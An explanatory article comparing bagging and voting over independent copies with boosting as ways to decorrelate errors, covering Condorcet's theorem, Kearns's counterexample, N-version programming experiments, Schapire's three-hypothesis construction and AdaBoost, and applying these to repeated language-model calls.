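# Boosting versus Voting over Independent Copies as Ways to Decorrelate Errors

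## Voting, bagging and boosting: what the comparison is about

Boosting and bagging are two machine learning methods for combining many unreliable predictions into one reliable prediction. Both run the same learning algorithm many times, get a somewhat different prediction rule from each run, and let the rules vote. The set of voting rules is called an ensemble, and both methods belong to ensemble learning. Voting doesn't help if all the rules make mistakes on the same questions. Bagging relies on chance to make their mistakes differ, while boosting does so deliberately by training each new rule mainly on what earlier rules got wrong. The contrast now matters in practice for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because the easiest way to get several answers from a model is to ask it the same question several times, which resembles bagging far more than boosting.

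### The vocabulary

A small problem from Dietterich (2002), in *Ensemble Learning*, illustrates the basic terms. The task is to tell from the spelling of an English word whether the letter k is sounded. It is sounded in *desk*, *think* and *hook*, and silent in *knave*. It is also silent in *back* and *quack* if we attribute the sound to the c. Each word paired with its right answer is a labelled example, and the six examples together are the training data. A learning algorithm takes training data and returns a hypothesis, a rule that gives an answer for any word. "Silent after c, otherwise sounded" is a hypothesis. Its error rate is the share of words it gets wrong, which depends on the words it is tested on. It misses only *knave* among the six training words, so its error rate on them is one in six. Its error rate on the rest of English is a separate number, and is the one that matters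 when the rule is used.

A majority vote applies several hypotheses to the same input and returns the output that more than half of them give. With more than two possible outputs, the usual rule is plurality, which returns the most frequent one. In a weighted vote, some hypotheses count more than others.

### Three voters who each err on 30% of questions

Suppose three voters are each wrong on 30% of a large set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's error on a question doesn't help predict whether the others are wrong on it, then all three are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of questions, and exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 18.9%. The majority is wrong in both cases, so the vote is wrong on 21.6% of questions, which is over a quarter fewer errors than a single voter makes. If all three voters are instead wrong on the same 30% of questions,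 the vote is also wrong on 30%, and adding the second and third voters doesn't improve accuracy.

The gap between independent and identical voters widens as voters are added. With twenty-one independent voters who each err on 30% of questions, the majority errs on about 2.6%; with twenty-one identical ones, it still errs on 30%. Dietterich's *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* states that an ensemble can beat each of its members only if the members are accurate, meaning better than guessing, and diverse, meaning that they make different errors. Accuracy matters because voting increases the error when independent voters are wrong more than half the time. If three such voters each err on 60% of questions, their majority errs on 64.8%.

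A majority vote can err less often than it does with independent voters, though discussions of voting often treat independence as the ideal. If three voters each err on 30% of questions and their errors never coincide, each question has at most one wrong vote, and the majority never errs. The majority would err on 45% of questions if the errors always came in pairs, which is worse than any one voter alone. The vote's error rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on how the errors overlap. Independent voters give 21.6% on average, and getting below that requires some way of steering the voters away from one another's mistakes.

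### Bagging

Breiman (1996) introduced and named bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", in *Bagging Predictors*. Bagging randomly draws examples from a labelled data set, with replacement, until the resample is as large as the original. Some examples appear more than once and others not at all; in a large data set, roughly 63% of the originals appear. The learning algorithm produces one hypothesis from each of several resamples (Breiman used fifty in the classification tests), and the hypotheses then take an unweighted vote. How much bagging helps depends on whether small changes in the data change the hypothesis much. Breiman calls a procedure "unstable" if they do. Decision trees, which classify a case by asking a chain of questions about its features, are unstable because a different first question changes all the later ones. Nearest-neighbour methods, which look up the most similar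 known examples, are stable, and bagging does little for them or makes them slightly worse.

### Boosting

Boosting requires only a weak learner, an algorithm whose hypotheses are slightly better than guessing on whatever weighting of the examples it is given. A hypothesis's edge is the amount by which its weighted accuracy exceeds one half. *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) illustrates the idea with a gambler who wants a computer program to pick winning horses. The gambler consults an expert, who cannot state a full theory of betting but, when shown the records of particular races, readily offers a rule of thumb that is a little better than guessing, such as backing the horse with the most recent wins. The most demanding part of the requirement is that the expert must be able to do this for any collection of races, including one chosen because all the earlier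 rules of thumb failed on it.

The standard boosting algorithm, AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, works in rounds. All training examples start with equal weight. In each round, the weak learner returns a hypothesis, and the algorithm raises the weight of the examples that the hypothesis got wrong and lowers the weight of those it got right. The weak learner then runs again on the reweighted data. After the last round, the algorithm combines the hypotheses in a weighted vote, giving more weight to those with lower weighted error. Schapire had proved in 1989 that some procedure of this general kind can turn any weak learner into an accurate one.

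### Blind variation and variation in response to errors

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm*, compared bagging and boosting because both combine many hypotheses by voting, so a difference in results points to the way each one varies the training data. Bagging draws each resample without regard to how earlier hypotheses performed, while boosting changes the data in response to their errors. Dietterich's survey likewise distinguishes ensembles whose members are built independently from those whose members are built in coordination.

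The six words illustrate the difference if the weak learner is an algorithm that finds the best rule testing a single letter next to the k. On the first run it returns "silent after c, otherwise sounded", which misses *knave*. Boosting then raises the weight of *knave*. Once that word counts for more than two ordinary words, the rule "silent before n, otherwise sounded" does better than the first, since it misses only *back* and *quack*. Boosting raises the weight of those two, and a third run can return "sounded after s, otherwise silent", which misses *think* and *hook*. None of the three rules is very accurate, but no two miss the same word, so their majority vote gets all six right.

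Bagging does not push the learner towards *knave* in this way. It draws six words at random, and about one time in three *knave* is not among them, so "silent after c" makes no mistakes on the resample. A different rule emerges only if the draw repeats *knave* several times or leaves out *back* and *quack*. Six words prove nothing about English, and a perfect score on training data means much less than a low error rate on new words, but the example does show how little boosting depends on chance. For real learners, Dietterich (1999) points out in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* that AdaBoost needs less instability than bagging does, because it can change the training set much more drastically, even placing most of the weight on a few examples.

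One disadvantage of boosting is that it must train its voters one after another, while bagging can train them all at once. Boosting also needs to know which answers were wrong. Labels provide this information in ordinary machine learning, but a user who asks a language model a new question usually has no label to check the answer against.

### Two kinds of independence

So far "independent" has had one meaning, but for repeated calls to a language model we need to distinguish two. A model writes its answer by drawing words at random from probabilities it computes, so the same question can get different answers on different calls. For a given question x, each call has a fixed chance of being right, called the per-question success rate, p(x). If no information passes between the calls, the outcome of the first does not change the chances of the second, and the calls are independent in the same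 sense as two tosses of a bent coin.

If we make two calls on each of a thousand questions, some easy and some hard, the second call will fail more often on questions where the first failed than it does overall, because a failure is evidence that the question is hard. The failures are therefore correlated across the thousand questions, even though no call influenced another.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, explains the difference with two imaginary populations of questions that have the same average accuracy, say 70%. In the first, every question has p(x) = 0.7. A majority of three calls is right with probability 3p² − 2p³ = 78.4%, which matches the 21.6% error rate of the three independent voters. In the second, the model is right on every call for 70% of the questions and wrong on every call for the other 30%, so a vote scores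 70% however many calls it uses. Calls on any single question are independent in both populations. However, failures are also independent across questions only in the first population, and the vote helps only there. An accuracy score from one call per question cannot distinguish the two populations.

The comparison between boosting and voting over copies depends on this difference. Independent copies are runs of the same model or algorithm that differ only in their random draws and get no feedback from one another, so they have the first kind of independence by construction. Whether they have anything like the second depends on how p(x) varies from question to question, and making more copies doesn't change that. Much the same is true of bagging, where p(x) is the share of resamples whose hypothesis gets x right. Boosting works on the second kind directly, since it aims to change which questions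 the next voter fails on.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of independence can differ in practice. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen openly available models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a part specific to each answer. The specific parts were effectively uncorrelated, as independent draws should be. Over the whole set of questions, however, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7%. Without the shared error, the reduction would have been 74–79%. The models were small by current standards and ran with their extended reasoning modes off,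 so the figures should not be carried over to the strongest systems. Averaging numbers also differs from taking a majority vote. Still, the pattern matches that of voters who are independent in the first sense and nearly identical in the second.

Using different models instead of copies does not necessarily decorrelate their errors. In a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model is a hard standard because one has to know beforehand which it is, and a vote that scores lower may still beat a typical member. The agreement on wrong options is therefore better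 evidence that the models share errors.

### Errors that compound

AI safety researchers care about this because many proposals for safe and capable AI build a large system out of many calls to one model, so small error rates compound. Such a system needs a way to stop errors from accumulating. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "reliability amplification" for this aim, and the obvious method to try is a vote over copies of the model.

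Voting over independent copies has had a striking success. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) note that a system with a 1% error rate per step should fail after about a hundred steps. They had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system treated each move as a separate question and sampled answers until one led every other by three votes. It finished without a wrong move. The conditions were favourable. Every prompt contained the strategy, so each call only had to carry out one small step, and in a preliminary check on 10,000 sampled steps, two independent runs never erred on the same one.

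Even so, the errors were not spread evenly across steps. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The researchers counted many more when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers lowered the number, but one step still needed eighteen rounds of voting before an answer won.

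## What voting over independent runs can and cannot remove

The oldest mathematical argument for voting assumes that every question is equally hard, which was not true in the Towers of Hanoi run. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury that settles a yes-or-no question by majority. Suppose that the number of jurors is odd, that each juror is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, the majority of a jury of three or more is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy rises towards 100% as jurors join. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often, and its accuracy falls towards zero. If p is exactly one half, a jury of any size does no better than a coin toss.

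To see why, add two jurors to a jury of 2k − 1. They can change the verdict only if it rested on a margin of one vote and both of them vote against it. They overturn a right verdict when both are wrong, and a wrong verdict when both are right. The difference between the two probabilities is the net gain in accuracy:

gain = C(2k − 1, k) · [p(1 − p)]^k · (2p − 1)

Here C(2k − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of 2k − 1. Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative exactly when p is below one half.

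Repeated calls to a language model on a single question meet Condorcet's conditions exactly, with the per-question success rate p(x) as p. The theorem therefore holds for each question separately, but it holds for a whole set of questions only if p(x) is the same for all of them.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

Write p̄ for the average of p(x) over the questions, which is the accuracy of a single call. Draw a question at random and make two calls. For a given question the calls are independent, so both are right with probability p(x)². Over all questions, the chance that both are right is therefore the average of p(x)². If correctness were independent across questions, that chance would be p̄². The average of a squared quantity minus the square of its average is the variance of that quantity, so the excess is Var(p(x)), and this is the covariance between the two calls' correctness.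 The correctness of one call, counted as 1 or 0, has variance p̄(1 − p̄). A correlation is a covariance divided by the variance of either variable when the two variances are equal, so the error correlation is

ρ = Var(p(x)) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

It is zero only if p(x) is constant, and one only if the model is either always right or always wrong on each question. Liu's two imaginary populations are these two extremes.

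Applying Condorcet's theorem to each question separately shows that, as the number of votes grows, a two-answer vote becomes certain to return the model's more probable answer. In the limit, the vote is wrong on every question where p(x) is below one half and on half of those where p(x) is exactly one half. Voting therefore removes the randomness of individual calls but not the errors on questions where the model's more probable answer is wrong.

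Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 80% of questions and a 20% chance on the other 20%. A single call then errs on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 24% of questions. The variance of p(x) is 0.0784 and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.1824, so ρ is about 0.43. The table compares the vote's actual error rate with the rate we would predict if errors were independent across questions.

| Votes | Error where p(x) = 0.9 | Error where p(x) = 0.2 | Error overall | Prediction under independence |
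|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 89.6% | 20.2% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 94.2% | 19.5% | 9.3% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 96.7% | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

Three votes remove most of the errors on the easy questions and add some on the hard ones. Five votes are the best choice in this example. Beyond five, more votes add more errors on the hard questions than they remove on the easy ones, because so few easy errors remain. Someone who knew only the 24% error rate and assumed independence would expect seven votes to reduce it to about 6%, but no number of votes brings it below 19.5%.

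Voting can raise the error rate to at most twice the average voter's, however the errors overlap, because a majority can be wrong on a question only if at least half the votes on it are wrong.

With more than two possible answers, a large plurality vote picks the right answer if that answer is the most probable one. A model that is right 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are scattered, but if it gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote picks that answer instead.

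### The effective number of votes

A common summary of correlation is the effective number of votes. The vote share is the fraction of the N votes that are right. Its variance contains N variance terms and N(N − 1) covariance terms, and they add up to

Var(vote share) = p̄(1 − p̄) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

Independent votes would give p̄(1 − p̄)/N. The correlated votes therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones:

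effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As the number of calls N grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.43, three calls count as about 1.6 independent votes, and a million count as about 2.3.

The formula describes how much the vote share varies, but it is easy to misread as a statement about accuracy. In *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, Zhu (2013) interpreted 1/ρ in terms of accuracy, suggesting that a large correlated collection behaves like an independent one of that size. Zhu's argument applied the central limit theorem where its conditions fail, and Zhu acknowledged that this was an abuse and that the resulting conclusions were speculative.

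The effective number of votes can mislead, because populations with the same p̄ and ρ can respond to voting in opposite ways. Suppose a model is always right on 57.6% of questions and right 43.3% of the time on the remaining 42.4%. Its single-call error is again 24% and ρ is again 0.43, so the effective number of votes is the same as before for every N. But three votes raise the error to 25.4%, and as N grows the error approaches 42.4%. The effective number can also be too pessimistic. If p(x) is 0.6 on half the questions and 0.92 on the other half, the single-call error is still 24% and ρ is 0.14. The effective number then never exceeds about seven, which suggests an error near 6%, but the actual error approaches zero because p(x) is above one half on every question. Predicting the effect of a large vote requires knowing the fraction of questions with p(x) below one half, which p̄ and ρ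 do not determine.

### Kearns's counterexample

The same obstacle appears when the voters are hypotheses from repeated runs of a learning algorithm. In a class project, *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, Kearns (1988) asked whether every problem with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient learner of any desired accuracy. The simplest way to build such a learner would be to run the weak learner many times on the same distribution of examples and let the hypotheses vote. Kearns called this algorithm MAJORITY and set out to discredit it.

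As Kearns pointed out, one of the paper's examples doesn't count against MAJORITY, though it seems to at first. Suppose that 1% of instances are trivially recognisable, and that sorting the others is as hard as a number-theoretic problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A learner can get the 1% right and toss a coin for the rest, which gives an accuracy of about 50.5%. Voting over coin tosses doesn't improve on this. But such a learner is not a weak learner, because it does no better than guessing on a weighting that leaves out the trivial 1%.

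The real counterexample uses strings of five binary digits, x1 to x5. A string is positive if x1 is 1. The learner considers only rules that require every digit on some list to be 1. It starts with all five digits on the list, so its first rule accepts only 11111. It then draws positive examples and crosses off any listed digit that is 0 in one of them. So far, this is a standard algorithm of Leslie Valiant's. Kearns added a stopping rule: after each crossing-out, the learner tests its current rule on fresh positive examples and stops once the rule accepts noticeably more than half of them. It doesn't need to test negative examples, because x1 is never crossed off and so the rule never accepts a negative string.

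Only four positive strings occur, with the weights in the table below. Each has a single 0 among the irrelevant digits, so a rule accepts it only if the learner has crossed off that digit. The last three weights add up to 0.49, so a run cannot halt before it draws 10111. When it draws 10111, it crosses off x2, which brings the accuracy to at least 0.51, and the run halts. It crosses off x3 only if it draws 11011 before 10111, which has probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.51) = 32%. The same calculation gives 32% for x4 and 0.01/(0.01 + 0.51) = 1.9% for x5.

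| Positive string | Weight | Digit to cross off | Runs that get it right | Large majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10111 | 0.51 | x2 | 100% | right |
| 11011 | 0.24 | x3 | 32% | wrong |
| 11101 | 0.24 | x4 | 32% | wrong |
| 11110 | 0.01 | x5 | 1.9% | wrong |

Kearns used only the last row. Nearly every run leaves x5 on the list, so the vote rejects 11110 and its error on the positive strings stays at 0.01 or more. That is enough to show that MAJORITY cannot reach arbitrary accuracy. In the full enumeration, a vote over many runs errs on 0.49 of the positives, while the average run errs on about 0.34. Just over half the runs return the rule "x1, x3, x4 and x5 must all be 1", so the vote makes the same decisions as that rule, which is the least accurate one that any run can return.

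Kearns's learner is contrived, because Valiant's algorithm would go on crossing off digits until only x1 remained if it were not stopped early. The example disproves the general claim that voting over independent runs makes every weak learner accurate, but it doesn't show how often ordinary learners behave this way. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) credited Kearns with showing that majority voting does not work in general, then proved that every weak learner can be made accurate by a method that changes the distribution of examples between runs.

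Zhu calls it a common misconception that Schapire's theorem justifies plain voting, and shows that plain voting can fail even when errors have little correlation. Suppose a test flags 90% of sick people and 60% of healthy ones. If half the people are sick, it errs on 35% of them, which is better than guessing. If many such tests vote, with nearly independent errors within each group, a majority will flag each healthy person, so the vote labels everyone sick and errs on 50%. When the two classes are equally common, Zhu's condition for a large vote to help is that the voters' average hit rate is at least one half and their average false-alarm rate is at most one half. This is the same condition on p(x) as before, with sick and healthy people as the two kinds of question.

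### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers met the problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs reliable by voting. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without communicating, all the versions run on each input, and the majority output is used. The Airbus A310 already used a version of this idea. Two separately written programs controlled its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. In their calculations, engineers usually assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

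Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why this doesn't follow. They imagined a population of programmers who might write the program and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x, which is 1 − p(x) in the notation used here. If the programmers are chosen at random, their programs fail independently on any given input. But they proved that failures on a randomly drawn input are independent only if θ(x) is constant, except on a set of inputs with zero probability. They thought a constant θ(x) was unlikely in most applications. They also noted that a low failure rate does not imply independence, because independence depends on how much θ(x) varies.

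Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples show that when some inputs are harder than others, a vote can need many more versions than independence would predict, even if no input causes most programs to fail. In one example, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and even the hardest input causes only 10% of programs to fail, so the vote's failure rate approaches zero as versions are added. But getting that rate below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, while the independence formula predicts five. In another example, some inputs cause more than half the programs to fail, and the vote's failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises if more are added. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ(x) varies in practice and chose the distributions for illustration.

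*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of an extensively checked reference program.

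The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, against a threshold of 2.33. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared classroom does not explain the overlap. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which one Virginia program failed, though fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

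Some faults came from common misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts of the task were hardest.

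The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students blamed casual methods and inadequate testing, and said that their own study of six programs in six languages had come out differently. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures were independent, even though different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of twenty programs that reached the same conclusion as theirs and whose team included one of the critics. The critics were right that small student projects are a poor guide to industrial software, but better development methods would mainly reduce the number of failures, and nobody in the dispute had produced data showing that the remaining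 failures would be independent.

In the table that Knight and Leveson published with their reply to critics, the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million and the average majority of three on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about one failure per million for a majority of three. Voting therefore removed over 90% of failures, but the remaining failure rate was still far higher than independence would predict. These are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the three-program votes were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

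People are asking the question again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with this. If all the versions come from one model with one prompt, they are draws from a single population, and Eckhardt and Lee's theorem applies to them as it did to the students' versions.

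The theorem leaves a way out, which is to draw the versions from different populations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA(x) or θB(x), and the chance that a program from each fails on a random input is

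P(both fail) = θ̄A · θ̄B + Cov(θA(x), θB(x))

where the bars denote averages over inputs. With a single method, the covariance becomes a variance and cannot be negative. With two methods it can be, if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose that method A fails 10% of the time on half the inputs and 50% on the other half, and that the pattern is reversed for method B. Each fails 30% of the time overall. Two programs written with method A both fail on 13% of inputs, independent failures would coincide on 9%, and one program from each method gives 5%.

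There is little evidence that real methods differ this way. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and negative in a second experiment, which they call rather contrived. They doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system in advance. The benefit is also clearest for systems that fail only if every version fails, such as a reactor with two independent shutdown programs, and it is not guaranteed for a majority vote of three. If the failures of three equally reliable methods always come in pairs, a mixed vote does worse than any single program, just as paired errors made the vote worse for the three voters who each erred on 30% of questions.

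### What independent runs do achieve

Voting over independent runs reduces variance. If a learner's hypotheses vary from run to run but, on almost every question, most of them are right, voting removes the errors that come from the luck of a particular run. Kearns's strings are an example, once the early stop is removed. Suppose each run of Valiant's original algorithm draws n positive examples and crosses off every digit that any of them rules out. A run leaves x5 on the list only if none of its examples is 11110, which has probability 0.99^n. With ten examples per run, most runs get that string wrong, and so does the vote. With 69 examples, the probability is just below one half, so a large vote gets every string right, while the average run still errs on about 0.5% of the positives. But the runs together use far more examples than any one of them, and a single run on all the data would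 do just as well.

Combining runs is more useful when nobody can pool the data. *Learning from a Population of Hypotheses* (Kearns and Seung, 1995) studies learners who each see a few random examples and pass on only a hypothesis. In the simplest case, the unknown target is a number f between 0 and 1, and a point is positive if it is at most f. Each learner sees one random point with its label and picks a random threshold that fits it. The threshold lies between the point and 1 if the label is positive, and between 0 and the point if it is negative.

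A majority vote over these learners is equivalent to taking the median of their thresholds. When f is 0, every point is negative and every learner guesses too high, so the median settles near 0.19 no matter how many learners vote. At any point below 0.19, more than half the learners are wrong. The average threshold, however, equals f/2 + 1/4. With enough learners, doubling the average and subtracting one half therefore recovers f from the same hypotheses as precisely as desired.

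This repair depends on knowing how the learners choose their thresholds and how the points are distributed. Kearns and Seung also describe learners for whom no repair is possible. If each learner places its threshold right next to the point it saw, the thresholds are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the target is, and even a very large population provides almost no information about the target. A user who combines calls to a language model rarely knows how the model's errors are distributed around the truth.

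The most favourable theorems about independent runs concern learners that are already strong. They come from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the study of how low an error a learner can guarantee, with high probability, from n random examples of an unknown rule. These theorems assume that the labels are correct and that the true rule belongs to a known class, whose richness is measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, d. The learner may return any rule in the class that fits all its training examples. In the worst case, a single such rule has an error of order (d/n) · ln(n/d), while the best possible learner achieves order d/n, ignoring a term for the required confidence.

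Larsen (2023), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging closes this gap. The learner must fit each resample perfectly, and the number of resamples needs to grow only logarithmically with n. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, split the data into three parts, fit a rule perfectly to each, and proved that the majority vote has optimal error on average and nearly optimal error with high probability.

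These proofs are compatible with Kearns's counterexample because they assume a different learner. Kearns's learner need only be slightly better than guessing, and it stops while its rule still gets almost half the positive examples wrong. The learners in the two optimality proofs must get every training example right, so their errors become rarer as n grows, and questions on which most runs fail become rarer too. Voting also reduces the error by no more than the logarithmic factor, ln(n/d). With a million examples and d = 100, that is a factor of about nine, ignoring constants, even in the worst case for a single rule. A language model that answers the same question repeatedly does not fit the proofs' assumptions either. Its calls are not trained on separate samples of labelled data, nothing guarantees that it is right on any particular set of questions, and measured error correlations between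 calls to the same model can be high.

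## How reweighting forces new errors

Kearns showed that repeated runs on one distribution of examples can keep failing on the same examples, so Schapire's 1990 proof changes the distribution between runs. Schapire first found a way to combine three hypotheses into a more accurate one, then applied this step recursively until the error was as low as desired.

### Three hypotheses from three distributions

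The construction starts from a learning algorithm that can reach an error of at most α, where α is below one half, on any distribution of examples. It has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on the original distribution to get h1.
2. Build a second distribution on which h1 is right exactly half the time. To draw an example from it, toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, draw from the original distribution until h1 gets an example right. If it lands tails, draw until h1 gets one wrong. Run the algorithm on these examples to get h2.
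3. Draw from the original distribution again, but keep only the examples on which h1 and h2 disagree. Run the algorithm on these to get h3.
4. Take a majority vote. If h1 and h2 agree, their answer stands, and otherwise h3 decides.

On the balanced distribution, h1 and its opposite are each right half the time. Neither does better than chance, so the algorithm must return something else as h2. If h2 were trained only on h1's mistakes in a yes-or-no problem, the algorithm could return the opposite of h1, which is right on all of those mistakes but adds no information to h1.

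To find the error of the vote, divide the original distribution into four parts according to which of the first two hypotheses is right:

| | h2 right | h2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| h1 right | x | w |
| h1 wrong | y | z |

For simplicity, let each hypothesis err at a rate of exactly α on the distribution that produced it. The vote is wrong if h1 and h2 are both wrong, which has probability z, or if they disagree and h3 is wrong, which has probability α(w + y). Since h1 errs with probability α, y equals α − z. Therefore

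vote error = z + α(w + α − z) = α² + αw + (1 − α)z

The balanced distribution gives half its weight to the examples that h1 gets right, which originally had weight 1 − α, and half to those it gets wrong, which had weight α. The error of h2 on it is therefore

w / (2(1 − α)) + z / (2α) = α

Multiplying both sides by 2α(1 − α) gives αw + (1 − α)z = 2α²(1 − α). The left side is exactly the part of the vote error that depends on h2, so

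vote error = α² + 2α²(1 − α) = 3α² − 2α³

Schapire proved that a majority vote of the three hypotheses is wrong with probability at most 3α² − 2α³ if each has error at most α on the distribution it was trained on. That is also the error rate of a majority of three voters who err independently at rate α. The construction therefore guarantees the accuracy of three independent voters without requiring the hypotheses to be independent.

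With α = 0.3, the bound is 21.6%, the same as for the three independent voters who each erred on 30% of questions. The table shows three of the ways h2 can have a 30% error on the balanced distribution.

| Where h2 errs | h1 and h2 both wrong | h1 and h2 disagree | Disagreements that h3 gets wrong | Vote error | h2's error on the original distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where h1 is right | 0% | 72% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 42% |
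| Equally often in both halves | 9% | 42% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Only where h1 is wrong | 18% | 12% | 3.6% | 21.6% | 18% |

If h2 avoids all of h1's mistakes, it makes so many new ones that the two disagree on 72% of cases, which h3 must then decide. If h2 makes only mistakes that h1 also makes, it makes few of them, and h3 has few cases to decide. The majority vote has exactly the same error rate either way.

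Applying the step to its own output lowers the error quickly. Three hypotheses with errors of 30% give a combined error of 21.6%, nine give 12.0%, 27 give 4.0% and 81 give 0.46%. If the initial error is close to one half, each level multiplies the edge by about 1.5. The second and third distributions may consist of rare examples, which makes them slow to collect. If h1 errs on one example in a thousand, finding one of its mistakes takes a thousand draws on average. Schapire's procedure avoids long waits by returning h1 or h2 if either is accurate enough.

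The algorithm needs an edge on every distribution because an edge on one fixed distribution is not enough in general. Schapire cites a result of Kearns and Valiant about monotone Boolean functions, which are yes-or-no functions of binary digits whose value never switches from yes to no when a 0 becomes a 1. If all inputs are equally likely, an efficient algorithm can learn these functions slightly better than guessing, but no efficient algorithm can learn them to arbitrary accuracy.

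### AdaBoost's update

AdaBoost replaces the nested groups of three with one sequence of rounds. In each round, as defined in Freund and Schapire's *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1995), the weak learner returns a hypothesis with weighted error ε on the current weights. The algorithm multiplies the weight of every example the hypothesis got right by ε/(1 − ε), then rescales all the weights to sum to one. In the final vote, the hypothesis has a voting weight of ln((1 − ε)/ε). These voting weights would be optimal if the hypotheses erred independently at their measured rates.

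After rescaling, the update divides the weight of each missed example by 2ε and the weight of each other example by 2(1 − ε). The missed examples had total weight ε before the update, so they have total weight ε/(2ε) = ½ after it. The most recent hypothesis therefore has an error of exactly one half under the new weights, just as h1 does in the second step of Schapire's construction.

For example, take ten training examples with weights of 0.1 each, and suppose the first hypothesis misclassifies examples 1 to 3. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its voting weight is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The algorithm divides the weights of the three misclassified examples by 0.6 and those of the other seven by 1.4, so each now weighs 1/6 or 1/14, respectively. The three misclassified examples now have the same total weight as the other seven.

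If the second hypothesis misses examples 4 to 6, it misses as many examples as the first, but its weighted error is lower, at 3/14 (21.4%). It therefore gets a higher voting weight, 1.30. The table shows how the weights change.

| Examples | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, missed by the first hypothesis | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 |
| 4–6, missed by the second | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 |
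| 7–10, missed by neither | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 |

A third hypothesis that misses examples 7 to 10 has a weighted error of only 18.2% and a voting weight of 1.50. No two of the three hypotheses miss the same example, so the vote is correct on all ten.

The general guarantee covers the training error, the share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong. Write ε_t for the weighted error in round t and γ_t for the edge, ½ − ε_t. Then

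training error ≤ ∏ 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)) ≤ exp(−2 Σ γ_t²)

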